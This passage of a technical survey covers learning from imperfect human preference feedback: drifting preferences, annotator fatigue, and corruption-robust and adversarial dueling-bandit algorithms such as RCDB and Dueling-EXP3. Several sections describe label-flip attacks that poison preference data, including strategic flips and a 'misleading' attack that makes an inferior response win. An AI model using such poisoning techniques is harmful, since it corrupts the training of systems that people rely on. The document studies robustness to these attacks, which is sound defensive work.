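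The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, using real ratings and simulated changes in preferences. At a moderate level of drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than an algorithm that always picked the response with the highest predicted rating. It beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 for choosing at random.

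Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy analyse a change that reverses an affected user's ratings, so the best response becomes the worst. Half of the users are affected, which tests whether an algorithm can forget some people's preferences while keeping other people's. It is a weaker test of the situation in their own example, where one person changes one preference. PEARL also learns from ratings of single responses once it is in use, so it could treat a rater's growing strictness as a change of taste.

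*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) applies discounting to preference feedback in settings that drift gradually or in cycles, but tests it only on synthetic data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the current rewards from a few recent examples, without retraining. It uses people's response times as well as their choices, because choices alone don't determine the rewards. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also adds time to DPO, but "time" there means the turn in a conversation, so the method doesn't address drift between labels.

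### Tracking each annotator's accuracy

In all these models, the rewards change while people's reliability stays the same. An older line of research assumes instead that the right answers are fixed and each annotator's accuracy changes.

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) estimates each annotator's accuracy with a particle filter, which keeps many weighted guesses and updates them after each label. Suppose half the weight is on guesses that an annotator is right 90% of the time and half on guesses of 60%. If the annotator then makes a clear mistake, the weight on the 90% guesses falls to 20% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4)), and the average estimate drops from 75% to 66%. The method also lets accuracy change a little at random between labels, so old evidence gradually matters less. It uses the estimates to decide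 which annotators to ask next.

Donmez and colleagues found that this method gave better labels than asking everyone and taking a majority vote, and that it tracked accuracy well without an answer key. However, Jung, Park and Lease point out in *Predicting Next Label Quality* (2014) that the evidence came entirely from simulations. The method assumes that accuracy follows a random walk, with no tendency to rise or fall, but in Jung and colleagues' data from real crowdworkers, one worker clearly got worse and another clearly improved.

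They proposed a more flexible rule for a hidden skill level x:

x_t = c + φ x_(t−1) + random noise

The chance of a correct label is the logistic function of x. If c is 0.1, φ is 0.9, x starts at −1 and there is no noise, the worker's accuracy rises from 27% to about 58% after ten labels and eventually levels off at 73%. Setting c to 0 and φ to 1 gives the random walk.

Jung and colleagues tested the rule on workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. When they used it to correct the workers' labels, 79% of the corrected labels matched expert judgements, compared with 71% when they used each worker's average accuracy so far and 59% for the original labels. The 79% excludes cases where the model had low confidence, so it can't be fairly compared with the figure for the original labels. The model also needs a record of which earlier answers each worker got right, and developers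 can't know this for most preference labels.

Neither rule tracks the time since an annotator last rested. Mou and colleagues included this in their system for deciding when to pass a picture to a human, by letting it learn how the human's accuracy changes over a session. With simulated annotators that followed the three CIFAR-10H workers' accuracy curves, one version of the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, though the smallest could be due to chance.

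Hiding the annotators' recent mistakes from the system lowered its score by at most 0.4 points, so most of the gain came from knowing the usual course of a session. But Mou and colleagues used the same person's curve for training and testing. Information about recent mistakes helped more when the annotator departed from the usual pattern.

### Is the newest label the best guide?

NS-DPO assumes that it is. This suits preferences that really have changed, and it suits annotators who improve with practice.

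Records of what people write and read offer modest support for discounting older data. *WASP* (2026) tested how much a person's earlier writing helps to predict their later writing. For product reviews, the prediction error was 2.45 with the person's most recent sample, 2.50 with their oldest and 2.54 with somebody else's, so the oldest reviews were about half as useful as the newest. For research abstracts, the error was 1.99 with the newest sample, 2.05 with the oldest and 2.06 with somebody else's. The oldest abstracts barely helped, perhaps because researchers move on to new topics. These two kinds of text would therefore need very different discounts.

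*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 lasting interests in records of what people engaged with online. People kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded. Discounting older evidence suits the interests that faded. For the others, it throws away evidence that is still valid, although new evidence keeps replacing it. The study does not cover preference labels, and what someone reads about is different from which answer they think is better.

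The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues is closer, because people repeatedly made pairwise choices. The researchers trained a model on each person's choices in one session and tested it on their choices in later sessions. For the 153 people whose answers and decision rules were both relatively unstable, the model's errors clearly increased with time in three of four tests. The increase was smaller for everyone else. Some people's choices may therefore go out of date within two weeks, though the errors would also increase if these people just became less consistent. The researchers suggest giving more weight to recent choices when people have good reasons for changing, and using noise-robust methods when the changes are random.

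The assumption does the most harm when annotators get tired. Suppose an annotator labels 300 pairs in one sitting and is right on 90% of the first 200 and 70% of the last 100. Overall, 83% of the labels are correct, but with a discount of 0.99 per label, the last 100 get two-thirds of the weight and the weighted accuracy falls to 77%. Discounting per day instead of per label avoids this, because all the labels from one sitting count equally. It doesn't help if annotators get worse over several weeks, as the students who labelled Setswana tweets may have done. It also doesn't help if they start pasting the task into a chatbot halfway through the project, because the discount gives the chatbot's labels more weight.

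Tuning γ on recent data doesn't solve the problem either. A developer might hold out the newest labels and choose the discount that gives the best predictions of them. If tired annotators have started picking the longer answer, a model trained with a strong discount will predict their labels well, and the strong discount will look like the right choice.

A model could instead use two clocks, one for the date and one for the time since the annotator last rested:

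P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s)(r(A, t) − r(B, t))))

Here, s is the position in the session and β(s) is the annotator's reliability at that point. The model could then give less weight to labels from late in a session and separately account for labels from months ago that may be out of date. To estimate both effects, a developer would need to show some of the same pairs early and late in sessions and again on later dates. The formula would still miss a tired annotator's habit of choosing longer answers, because β can only weaken a preference.

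## What does an adversarial feedback model assume and guarantee?

Noise models assume a rule for how labels go wrong, and drifting-preference models assume a limit on how much rewards can change. Adversarial models instead guarantee a limit on how badly an algorithm can do in the worst case.

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for two models. In a corruption model, preferences stay fixed and an opponent may flip up to C labels. In an arbitrary-preference model, the preferences themselves may change in any way from one round to the next, and nobody tampers with the labels. If response A suddenly starts losing to B, the new labels are errors under a corruption model but reflect what people now want under an arbitrary-preference model.

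### Learning from duels

Most of this theory concerns dueling bandits, such as a chatbot service that learns from its users' choices between two responses. The algorithm has to learn while it is serving users, and regret measures what those users lose in the meantime. If the algorithm shows responses a and b, Di and colleagues define the regret of that round as

2r(best) − r(a) − r(b)

Suppose the three possible responses have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. Showing the two worst gives a regret of 1.0, and showing the two best gives a regret of 0.2. Regret is zero only if the algorithm shows the best response twice, but it learns nothing from that comparison. It therefore has to incur some regret early on to find out which response is best.

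Theorists look mainly at how fast total regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If total regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and grows with the square root of T, it will reach 1,000 after a million rounds, and the average regret per round will fall from 0.01 to 0.001. If total regret grows in proportion to T, the average stays the same however many labels the algorithm collects.

Regret suits ordinary RLHF less well as a measure, because developers collect labels first and train afterwards. Showing a poor response to a paid annotator harms no user, so developers care more about the quality of the finished model. The theory is still relevant because it shows how many bad labels a learner can tolerate.

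### A budget of flipped labels

Di and colleagues model the reward of each response as a weighted sum of d known features, which might include length or politeness, and the algorithm must learn the weights. The annotator chooses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar curve, and the opponent sees the choice before deciding whether to flip the label.

Because the random draw comes first, ordinary inconsistency doesn't count towards the budget C, and only flips made after the draw do. Someone who clicks at random on a tenth of comparisons flips about 5% of all labels, or 500 in 10,000.

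The opponent's knowledge matters as much as the number of flips. In an earlier model by Agarwal and colleagues (2021), researchers call the opponent weak because it had to decide which comparisons to spoil before the algorithm picked a pair. The opponent in Di and colleagues' model is strong because it can wait for the comparisons that matter most.

Early algorithms performed poorly even with small budgets. Di and colleagues trace such budgets to Lykouris and colleagues, who in 2018 studied bandits that receive numerical rewards. Their regret bound was C times worse than the bound without corruption. A year later, Gupta and colleagues obtained a bound in which corruption adds a separate term instead of multiplying the regret. Di and colleagues obtained an additive bound for comparisons between responses described by features.

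### Why the algorithm discounts unfamiliar pairs

Their algorithm, called robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), gives each label a weight that depends on how familiar the comparison is. It keeps a record of the feature differences it has already seen. If it has often compared long responses with short ones, its uncertainty about another such pair is low. If it has never compared a formal response with a casual one, its uncertainty is high. For a pair with uncertainty u, the weight is

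w = min(1, α/u)

Labels on unfamiliar pairs are the most informative, but they also do the most damage when they are false, because there are few other labels to contradict them.

Leaving aside a constant that depends on the shape of the probability curve, the threshold α is √d/C. With d = 5 features and a budget of C = 100 flips, α is about 0.022. A label on a pair with an uncertainty of 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.045, and one on a pair with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets 0.22. Only labels on pairs with an uncertainty of 0.022 or less get full weight.

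On the scale RCDB uses to measure its own error, a single flip can shift the estimate by at most the weight times the uncertainty. The formula keeps that product at or below α, which is about 0.022 here. All 100 flips together can therefore shift the estimate by at most 100α = √5, or about 2.2. Ordinary randomness in people's choices already causes an error of about this size, so the flips don't change how the error grows.

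RCDB then picks the pair of responses with the highest total of estimated rewards and a bonus for pairs whose difference is still uncertain. The bonus makes RCDB explore, even though the algorithm gives little weight to the first feedback it receives on a new kind of pair.

RCDB gives honest labels on unfamiliar pairs the same low weight as flipped ones, so it learns more slowly. This happens even if nobody flips a label, because the weights depend on the number of flips it is set to tolerate, not the number that occur.

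The weights also don't depend on who gave a label or when. A label from the end of a long shift gets full weight if the pair is familiar, while a careful label from the first morning may get almost none if the pair is unfamiliar. Giving early labels less weight happens to discount annotators' least reliable work if they improve with practice, but it discounts their best work if they tire over the course of a project.

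### The guarantee and its limit

Di and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithms, RCDB's total regret is at most of the order of

(d√T + dC) / slope constant

The slope constant is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward differences into probabilities. Where the curve is flat, two reward differences can give nearly the same win rate, so it takes many labels to tell them apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, a reward difference of 4 gives a win rate of 98% and a difference of 5 gives 99%. The slope is 0.25 at a reward difference of 0, 0.10 at a difference of 2 and 0.018 at a difference of 4.

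The second algorithm, designed for the Bradley–Terry curve, removes the slope constant from the √T term. This is possible because an improving algorithm mostly compares good responses with each other, where the curve is steep. The constant remains in the corruption term because a strong opponent can save its flips for pairs on the flat part of the curve.

No algorithm can do much better. To prove this, Di and colleagues consider a problem with d options, one of which beats every other option 75% of the time. The others are equally good. The opponent knows which option is best and replaces the results of that option's first C comparisons with coin flips.

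Suppose there are 5 options and C is 100. An algorithm can't learn whether an option is special until it has compared that option more than 100 times. In 125 rounds it shows 250 options, counting repeats, so at most two of the five can have appeared more than 100 times, and at least three are still candidates. In this problem the algorithm loses 0.5 in every round that leaves out the special option, so its losses before it can find that option are of the order of dC.

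The lower bound depends on the adversary answering at random on the comparisons that would reveal the best response. An inattentive annotator also answers at random, but doesn't single out those comparisons.

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) extends the lower bound to feedback that arrives after a delay. The new bound keeps the dC term for corruption and adds a term for the delay.

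### When nobody knows the budget

RCDB needs a value for C, the number of flips, before it starts. A developer who doesn't know this number has to choose a tolerance. If the actual number of flips is below the tolerance, the guarantee holds with the tolerance in place of C. If it is above, the guarantee doesn't apply, though the algorithm may still work.

Setting the tolerance at √T is a natural choice because it makes the two terms of the bound equal, so the protection only doubles the bound. This tolerance allows 100 flips in 10,000 labels (1%) and 1,000 flips in a million (0.1%). The share of flipped labels that RCDB can tolerate while only doubling the bound therefore shrinks as the dataset grows.

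A better algorithm can't avoid the trade-off between low regret on clean data and robustness to corruption. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a theorem by He and colleagues about linear bandits, which receive numerical rewards that depend on features. If an algorithm doesn't know C and its regret on clean data is at most R, a strong opponent can make its regret grow in proportion to T with corruption on the order of R/d, where d is the number of features. For example, if R is 500 and d is 5, corrupting on the order of 100 rewards is enough. An algorithm that learns quickly from clean data must rely on a few informative observations, so the opponent needs to corrupt only those.

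A conversion by Wei and colleagues can remove the need to know C against weaker opponents, under certain conditions. Tired annotators don't know which comparisons an algorithm relies on, so the impossibility result may be too pessimistic for them.

### Four simulated attacks

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on simulated choices with 5 features, 32 possible options and 2,000 rounds. The opponent could flip 45 labels, about 2% of the total, and RCDB received this number as an input. Each result is an average of ten runs.

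| Attack | What the opponent does until the 45 flips run out |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Flips every label from the start |
| Random | Flips each label with a fixed probability |
| Adversarial | Flips only labels that agree with the true preference |
| Misleading | Makes one inferior option win all its comparisons |

RCDB had lower regret than three existing algorithms under the greedy and random attacks, and performed well under the other two attacks. One of those algorithms, MaxPairUCB, chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB but weights all labels equally, so RCDB's weighting probably explains its advantage over MaxPairUCB. The researchers tuned the existing algorithms to each attack, but RCDB's setting depended only on the number of flipped labels.

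CoLSTIM, another of the three, came closest to matching RCDB under the greedy and random attacks but seemed the most vulnerable to the misleading attack. An algorithm can therefore handle random errors fairly well and still be easy to manipulate.

In a further test, the opponent flipped between 20 and 200 labels, all at the start. RCDB's regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of flips, as the theorem predicts, and stayed below that of the other algorithms. Flipping labels at the start imitates annotators who misunderstand their instructions in the first week reasonably well, but it imitates fatigue poorly, because fatigue would put the errors near the end of a shift. The random attack is closer to everyday carelessness, but it stops after 45 flips, whereas careless people keep making mistakes.

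### What happens with a steady error rate

In a project with 5 features and 10,000 labels, the first term of the bound, d√T, is 500. With 100 flips, dC is also 500, so corruption only doubles the bound. But if 10% of labels flip throughout the project, C is 1,000 and dC is 5,000. At that rate, doubling the number of labels also doubles C, so the corruption term grows linearly with T.

The table shows the average regret per round that the bound allows, leaving out the slope constant and other fixed factors:

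| Rounds | 100 flips in total | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.550 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.516 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.505 |

The algorithm is certain to improve if the number of flipped labels is fixed. But if a steady 10% of labels are flipped, the bound on its loss never falls below 0.5 per round, even before dividing by the slope constant of the Bradley–Terry curve. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, that constant is about 0.1, so the bound never falls below nearly 5 per round. No algorithm can lose more than 4 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing.

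A lower error rate only delays the problem. If a fraction e of labels flips, dC exceeds d√T once there are more than 1/e² labels. That threshold is 100 labels when 10% of them flip, 400 at 5% and 10,000 at 1%. Preference datasets are often much larger than this.

Yet random flips at a rate of 10% do little harm, because they leave every pair in the right order. The theorem of Di and colleagues can even show this, if the designer treats the flips as part of the annotators' randomness instead of as corruption. The theorem covers any smooth, rising curve whose probabilities for A and B add up to 1. If p is the original probability of choosing A, then

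0.1 + 0.8p

is another such curve, with a slope 0.8 times as steep. No corruption is left, so C is zero. The bound rises from 500 to 500/0.8, or 625, and grows only with the square root of T. The same flips would add 5,000 if the designer counted them as corruption. To use the new curve, the designer has to know the flip rate, as with the corrected penalty for DPO.

The two bounds differ so much because an opponent can concentrate the flips. An opponent must flip 20% of a response's comparisons to lower its win rate from 70% to 50%. With 1,000 flips, it could make the best response look no better than its rival in 5,000 comparisons, half of the project. The same number of random flips would be spread over all the comparisons and leave the best response ahead.

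Some human errors are concentrated too, such as a preference for fluent answers with subtle mistakes, but the corruption model doesn't help much with these either. If a tenth of pairs are of this kind and 60% of their labels flip, C reaches 600 after 10,000 labels and keeps growing. The guarantee is useful only for errors that stop or become rarer. This could happen with the errors Cheng and colleagues study, which become smaller as people learn.

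Di and colleagues had deliberate manipulation in mind, not tired annotators. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies a flip budget to DPO and explicitly contrasts strategic flips with random annotation errors. A limited number of well-chosen flips is a realistic assumption for an attacker who controls a few accounts.

### Preferences that can change in any way

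*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) is motivated by preferences that change over time. What people want to watch can depend on the day and the hour, and the relevance of a website can change unpredictably. In the paper's model, each round has its own table of the probabilities that each of K options would beat each of the others. The tables can differ from round to round without any limit, but the opponent has to write them all in advance and can't react to the algorithm's choices.

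This freedom makes it hard to define the best option. Many dueling-bandit algorithms look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. Bradley–Terry guarantees one as long as a single option has the highest reward, but real preferences may not have one. Suppose A beats B in 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. Each option then loses to another, which can happen when people in a group care about different things. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) points to a dataset of web search results that has no Condorcet winner.

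Saha and colleagues use the Borda score instead. An option's Borda score is the probability that it beats an opponent picked at random from the other options:

- A scores (0.8 + 0.4)/2, or 0.6.
- B scores (0.2 + 0.6)/2, or 0.4.
- C scores (0.6 + 0.4)/2, or 0.5.

A therefore wins, although most people prefer C to A. Every table of probabilities gives every option a Borda score, so there is always a highest score, possibly tied. The scores can also be added across rounds. The best option in hindsight is the one with the highest total, and regret measures how far the algorithm's choices fall short of it.

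A Borda score depends on which other options are available. If a developer adds several weak responses that A beats only narrowly and C beats easily, C can overtake A without anybody changing their mind. A developer who compares Borda scores across two batches whose responses came from different models could mistake the change for drift.

### Estimating scores from single duels

The algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, works as follows:

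1. Give every option a probability, starting with equal ones.
2. Draw two options independently and ask which is better.
3. If the first option wins, credit it with 1/(K × its probability × its opponent's probability).
4. Raise the probabilities of options with more total credit, but keep a minimum for every option.

The division in step 3 compensates for options that the algorithm rarely draws. With ten options, an option drawn with probability 0.2 earns a credit of 10 for beating one drawn with probability 0.05, but only 2.5 for beating another drawn with probability 0.2. Averaged over all possible draws, the credits match the true scores, even if the preferences change every round. But individual credits vary a lot, which slows learning.

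Saha and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of the order of K^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. With 10 options (K) and 10,000 rounds (T), the formula gives a regret of 1,000, or 0.1 per round. Reducing that to 0.01 per round takes 10 million rounds. If regret grew with the square root of T, the same reduction would take 1 million rounds.

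The proof shows why learning takes so long. In it, half the options are strong and half are weak, and a strong option beats a weak one 90% of the time. One strong option does slightly better than that against the weak ones, which gives it the highest Borda score. The strong options tie with one another, so comparing them doesn't show which is best. To find the best one, the algorithm has to keep showing weak options, and each of those comparisons adds about 0.2 to its regret. A chatbot service in this position would have to show users many bad responses to learn which of its good ones was best.

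The opponent chooses the best option's advantage, ε, to make the algorithm's loss as large as possible. With K options and T rounds, the algorithm loses about K/ε² if it finds the best option and about εT if it gives up. With 10 options, 10 million rounds and an advantage of 0.01, it loses about 100,000 either way.

Learning is much faster if preferences vary but one option stays ahead on average. Saha and colleagues assume that, at every round, this option's Borda score averaged over the rounds so far exceeds every other option's by at least Δ. An algorithm can then compare random pairs until one option is clearly ahead and show only that option from then on. Its regret is on the order of K log(T)/Δ². The assumption would suit tastes that vary with the time of day around a stable favourite.

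The T^(2/3) rate also applies when people choose from more than two options. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024) proves the same lower bound for algorithms that show several options and learn only which one won.

### No difference between error and preference

Arbitrary-preference models don't treat any label as a mistake. The probabilities in each round's table describe how people would choose, whatever the reason. If tired annotators start to pick the longer response without reading, the longer response gets a higher Borda score, and an algorithm that learns to prefer length has low regret. In a corruption model, the same labels would count as flips, and the target would still be what people wanted before they got tired.

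The guarantee doesn't ensure that the algorithm keeps up with real changes either, because Saha and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best single option over the whole period. Ensuring that it keeps up would require a guarantee on dynamic regret.

### When a comparison affects what happens next

In all these models, the two options in one round don't affect the next round. In a conversation, though, a response influences the user's next question. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) studies episodes of H steps in which each pair of options can change the situation that follows. Preferences may still change arbitrarily between episodes.

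The best possible regret provably still grows with T^(2/3), but it is H^(1/3) times what it would be if the compared pairs had no effect on later steps, where H is the number of steps in an episode. An eight-step episode therefore doubles the regret. In the hardest example, the comparisons that reveal the best option also lead to worse situations for the rest of the episode, so exploring adds more regret than one bad round would.

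In every situation, the algorithm uses a fixed share of its choices to compare two random options. One such comparison gives an unbiased estimate of every option's Borda score. When episodes last one step, the problem becomes the dueling bandit that Saha and colleagues studied.

Preferences can also change while an opponent corrupts the feedback. Di and Gu (2026) study this combination in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Their algorithm's regret is again of order d√T + dC, and it also needs C as an input.

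The difficulty comes from dividing each reward by the probability of choosing that option, which makes the estimates unbiased. An algorithm that tries an option 1% of the time multiplies each reward it sees for that option by 100, so an opponent who corrupts only those rewards gets 100 times the effect. Dueling-EXP3 has the same weakness, because a false win over a rarely drawn option produces a large credit.

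### Algorithms for random and adversarial preferences

A designer often doesn't know whether preferences will be stable. An algorithm built for stable preferences may fail if preferences change, and one built for the worst case does unnecessary work if preferences stay stable. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms have good guarantees in both cases, so the designer doesn't need to know which one applies.

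*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gave the first dueling bandit algorithm that is near-optimal for both stochastic and adversarial preferences. It runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm, one for each side of the duel. Each copy picks an option and scores it by whether it beat the other copy's option. The regret of the duels is the average regret of the two copies, so any guarantee for the standard algorithm carries over.

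With K options and T rounds, regret is of the order of √(KT) when preferences change arbitrarily. It is of the order of K log(T)/Δ when preferences are stable and a Condorcet winner beats every other option by a margin of at least Δ. With 10 options and a margin of 10 percentage points, going from a million rounds to 100 million raises √(KT) from about 3,200 to 32,000, but K log(T)/Δ only from about 1,400 to 1,800.

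The first figure grows with the square root of T rather than T^(2/3) because Saha and Gaillard measure how often one fixed option would have beaten the options that the algorithm chose, instead of using Borda scores. Each copy gets direct feedback on how well its own option did, so neither has to compare good options with weak ones.

Saha and Gaillard also cover corrupted labels, which they attribute to "system noise" rather than to an attacker. According to the comparison by Di and colleagues, flips add about C to the regret in that setting. This is less than dC, but the opponent is weaker and the options have no features. A steady flip rate of 10% would still add a term that grows in proportion to T.

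As with RCDB, the designer can avoid that term by not counting steady random flips as corruption. Such flips leave the probabilities constant over time, so the guarantee for stable preferences applies. Akash and colleagues prove a result that gives the exact cost, although they derived it for a different purpose. They wanted to use a two-option algorithm on a system that shows many options at once, so they filled the slots with copies of just two. Some contests are then between identical copies, and this pulls the observed win rate towards 50%. If the true rate is p, the observed rate is

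(1 − b)/2 + bp

where b depends on the number of slots. Setting b to 0.8 gives 0.1 + 0.8p, exactly the effect of a 10% flip rate. Their proof shows that the best option stays the same and that the worst-case bound rises by a factor of 1/b, or 1.25. When preferences are stable, the main term of the bound rises by 1/b², or about 1.6, the same factor by which 10% flips increase the number of labels that robust DPO needs. The algorithm doesn't have to know the flip rate, because it only needs the options in the right order.

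Akash and colleagues also developed an algorithm for Borda scores that starts by assuming preferences are stable and checks whether the results fit that assumption. If the results vary more than chance would allow, it switches permanently to a method for arbitrary preferences. A steady error rate wouldn't trigger the switch, but an afternoon when annotators were very tired might, and the algorithm would then keep using the slower method after they had rested.

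## Is imperfect feedback easier to learn from than hostile feedback?

Ordinary annotators make mistakes but aren't trying to mislead anyone, so an algorithm might learn more easily from them than from an opponent. Cheng and colleagues studied this question mathematically, using a model in which an opponent can distort people's judgement in any way, but by less and less over time. They limit the opponent because they think full hostility is too pessimistic a model of people and could make algorithms needlessly cautious. They don't treat errors as purely random because people's errors can depend on what they have already seen.

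### Distortions under a shrinking cap

In each round t, a user compares two options, a and b, and chooses a with probability

P(a over b) = σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + c_t)

Here μ is the utility of an option, which plays the role of the reward, and σ is the logistic function or a similar curve. The distortion c_t is the user's error in judging how much better a is. It can depend on the pair and on everything that has happened so far, but its size has a limit:

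|c_t| ≤ constant × t^(ρ−1)

The imperfection rate ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that people improve faster. Over T rounds, the total distortion is at most of the order of T^ρ. If the constant is 1, the limits are:

| ρ | Cap in round 1 | Cap in round 100 | Cap in round 10,000 | T^ρ for 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
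| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

A distortion is much weaker than a flipped label. With the logistic curve, a distortion of 0.1 shifts a 50/50 split to 52.5/47.5, so it changes about one label in 40.

### Why the shrinking cap doesn't help

Cheng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

d × max(√T, T^ρ)

where d is the number of features that describe an option. This holds even if the algorithm knows ρ. The √T comes from the ordinary randomness of people's choices, so distortion changes the rate only when ρ is above 0.5. With 10,000 rounds and a ρ of 0.75, T^ρ is ten times √T. The formula has the same form as the limit for flipped labels, with T^ρ in place of the number of flips.

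The proof starts with a simpler problem in which users give each option a numerical score. Suppose responses differ only in formality, and a user's utility for formality a is θa − a²/2, so the user's ideal formality is θ. The algorithm must determine whether θ is 0.316 or −0.316, and it can only show responses between those two levels. If the distortion cancels the θa term, the user gives formal and casual responses the same scores, whichever they prefer. This takes a distortion of at most 0.316², or 0.1, which the cap for a ρ of 0.75 still allows in round 10,000.

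The algorithm therefore never learns the user's ideal. Its safest choice is a neutral response, which loses 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. Cheng and colleagues show that replacing scores with comparisons doesn't make the problem easier.

The user in this example never improves. The definition allows this because it sets only an upper limit on the error, and a constant error of 0.1 is always within that limit. The user doesn't have to be hostile, since someone who doesn't notice formality would give the same scores.

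The factor of d is less certain than the growth with T, because the proof as written cancels the effect of one feature at a time. Cancelling the effects of all d features at once can take up to d times as much distortion.

### Why the result is only a hint

Cheng and colleagues write only that their result "hints" that imperfect feedback may be no easier to learn from than hostile feedback. Their formula matches earlier limits for hostile feedback, but those limits apply to different problems. The earlier limits covered either a fixed list of options or a utility that is a weighted sum of features. Their main result covers a continuous range of options, such as videos described by lists of numbers, and a utility that curves down from a single peak.

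Within this new setting, the best guarantees do differ. Suppose the total distortion over T rounds is of the order of √T. If the distortion has to shrink on a schedule, the guaranteed regret is also of the order of √T, or about 100 for 10,000 rounds. If the same total can occur at any time, the best guarantee from Cheng and colleagues' analysis is of the order of T^(2/3), or about 460. They leave open whether shrinking errors are easier to handle or whether a better algorithm for the second case has yet to be found.

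The answer is clearer when utility is a weighted sum of features. Cheng and colleagues prove the same lower limit for this case, and the guarantee of Di and colleagues for flipped labels grows with T at the same rate. An opponent who can flip labels can also imitate a small distortion by flipping a few, so learning from flipped labels is the harder problem. If an algorithm for the harder problem already reaches the limit for the easier one, knowing that errors shrink can't improve the growth rate.

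### Smaller steps for less reliable users

The algorithm that Cheng and colleagues propose, RoSMID, searches for the best option a little at a time:

1. Start with a guess at the best option.
2. Pick a random direction and find a second option close to the guess in that direction.
3. Ask the user which of the two is better.
4. Use the answer to estimate which way utility rises, and move the guess a small step that way.

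The steps are proportional to

√(log T) / (d × T^max(0.5, ρ))

With 10,000 rounds, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the algorithm's steps ten times smaller. Each distorted answer then does less harm, but the algorithm also learns more slowly from undistorted ones. RoSMID's regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

To prove this, Cheng and colleagues use the fact that a distorted answer does less damage when the guess is near the best option. A rough bound on regret limits how far the guesses can be from the best option, which limits the damage from distortion and gives a tighter bound on regret. They repeat this argument, and each pass halves the gap between the exponent in the bound and ρ. The repeated argument is the only part of the proof that needs distortions to shrink.

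A developer who doesn't know ρ has to choose how cautious to be. If steps are proportional to T^(−α), with α at least 0.5, a larger α makes them smaller and more cautious. With α at 0.5, the method tolerates total distortion up to about T^0.75, and raising α to 0.9 increases that limit to about T^0.95. But on some problems with no distortion, regret is at least of the order of T^α. Over 10,000 rounds, T^α is 100 when α is 0.5 and about 4,000 when α is 0.9.

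The researchers simulated users with five features over 100,000 rounds, averaging five runs for each setting. For values of ρ from 0.5 up to just under 1, RoSMID's regret grew more slowly than T^ρ, consistent with the theorem. When the algorithms weren't given ρ, RoSMID did best, but an older method called Sparring, which has no guarantee, did about as well. The simulated users improved because the researchers programmed them to, so these tests don't show whether real people improve.

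### Do people's errors really shrink?

Cheng and colleagues cite four works for the claim that errors shrink with experience. Two are about how people choose between trying new options and sticking with familiar ones. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Cohen, McClure and Yu, 2007) reviews how the brain manages this trade-off. The other, by Wilson and colleagues, introduced a gambling task that *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes in detail. People choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts, in games of 5 or 10 rounds. The experimenters fix the first four choices. The payouts can change between games, so people have to start learning again.

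Results from these games are weak evidence about annotators. The games are very short, and players learn something from each payout about how good their choice was. An annotator who compares two answers about tax usually doesn't find out whether the advice worked.

The other two works assume that users improve. One, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), models people discovering their tastes as they try what a system recommends. Its algorithm has regret of order d² × T^(1/2+γ), where a higher γ means that the user learns more slowly. When γ reaches 1/2, regret grows in proportion to T. Cheng and colleagues' lower bound for weighted sums shows that this dependence on T is the best possible.

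In this model, people get better at judging only the kinds of items they have tried. By the same logic, an annotator who has spent a month comparing recipes could be a beginner again when the project moves to tax questions. Yao and colleagues also describe a trap in which a user underrates an unfamiliar item, turns it down, and so never gets the experience that would correct the mistake.

### Fatigue that returns every session

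Real annotators sometimes improve and sometimes get worse, and they can tire again the day after a good night's rest. Suppose an annotator labels 200 pairs per session and is tired for the last 50. While tired, they favour the longer response by 0.5, however close the two are in quality. The total distortion is 25 per session, 1,250 after 10,000 labels, and 12,500 after 100,000.

The total grows in proportion to T, so ρ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, just as when labels are flipped at a steady rate. RoSMID would also hardly learn, because with 10,000 rounds its steps would be 100 times smaller than with a ρ of 0.5.

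Any finite project can satisfy the definition if the constant is large enough, but longer projects need larger constants, which weaken the guarantee. To allow a distortion of 0.5 with a ρ of 0.75, the constant would have to be 5 in round 10,000 and about 16 in round one million.

Fatigue does less harm if it only makes people worse at telling responses apart, because they still choose the better one more often than not. RoSMID would learn more slowly from these answers, but its updates would be in the right direction on average.

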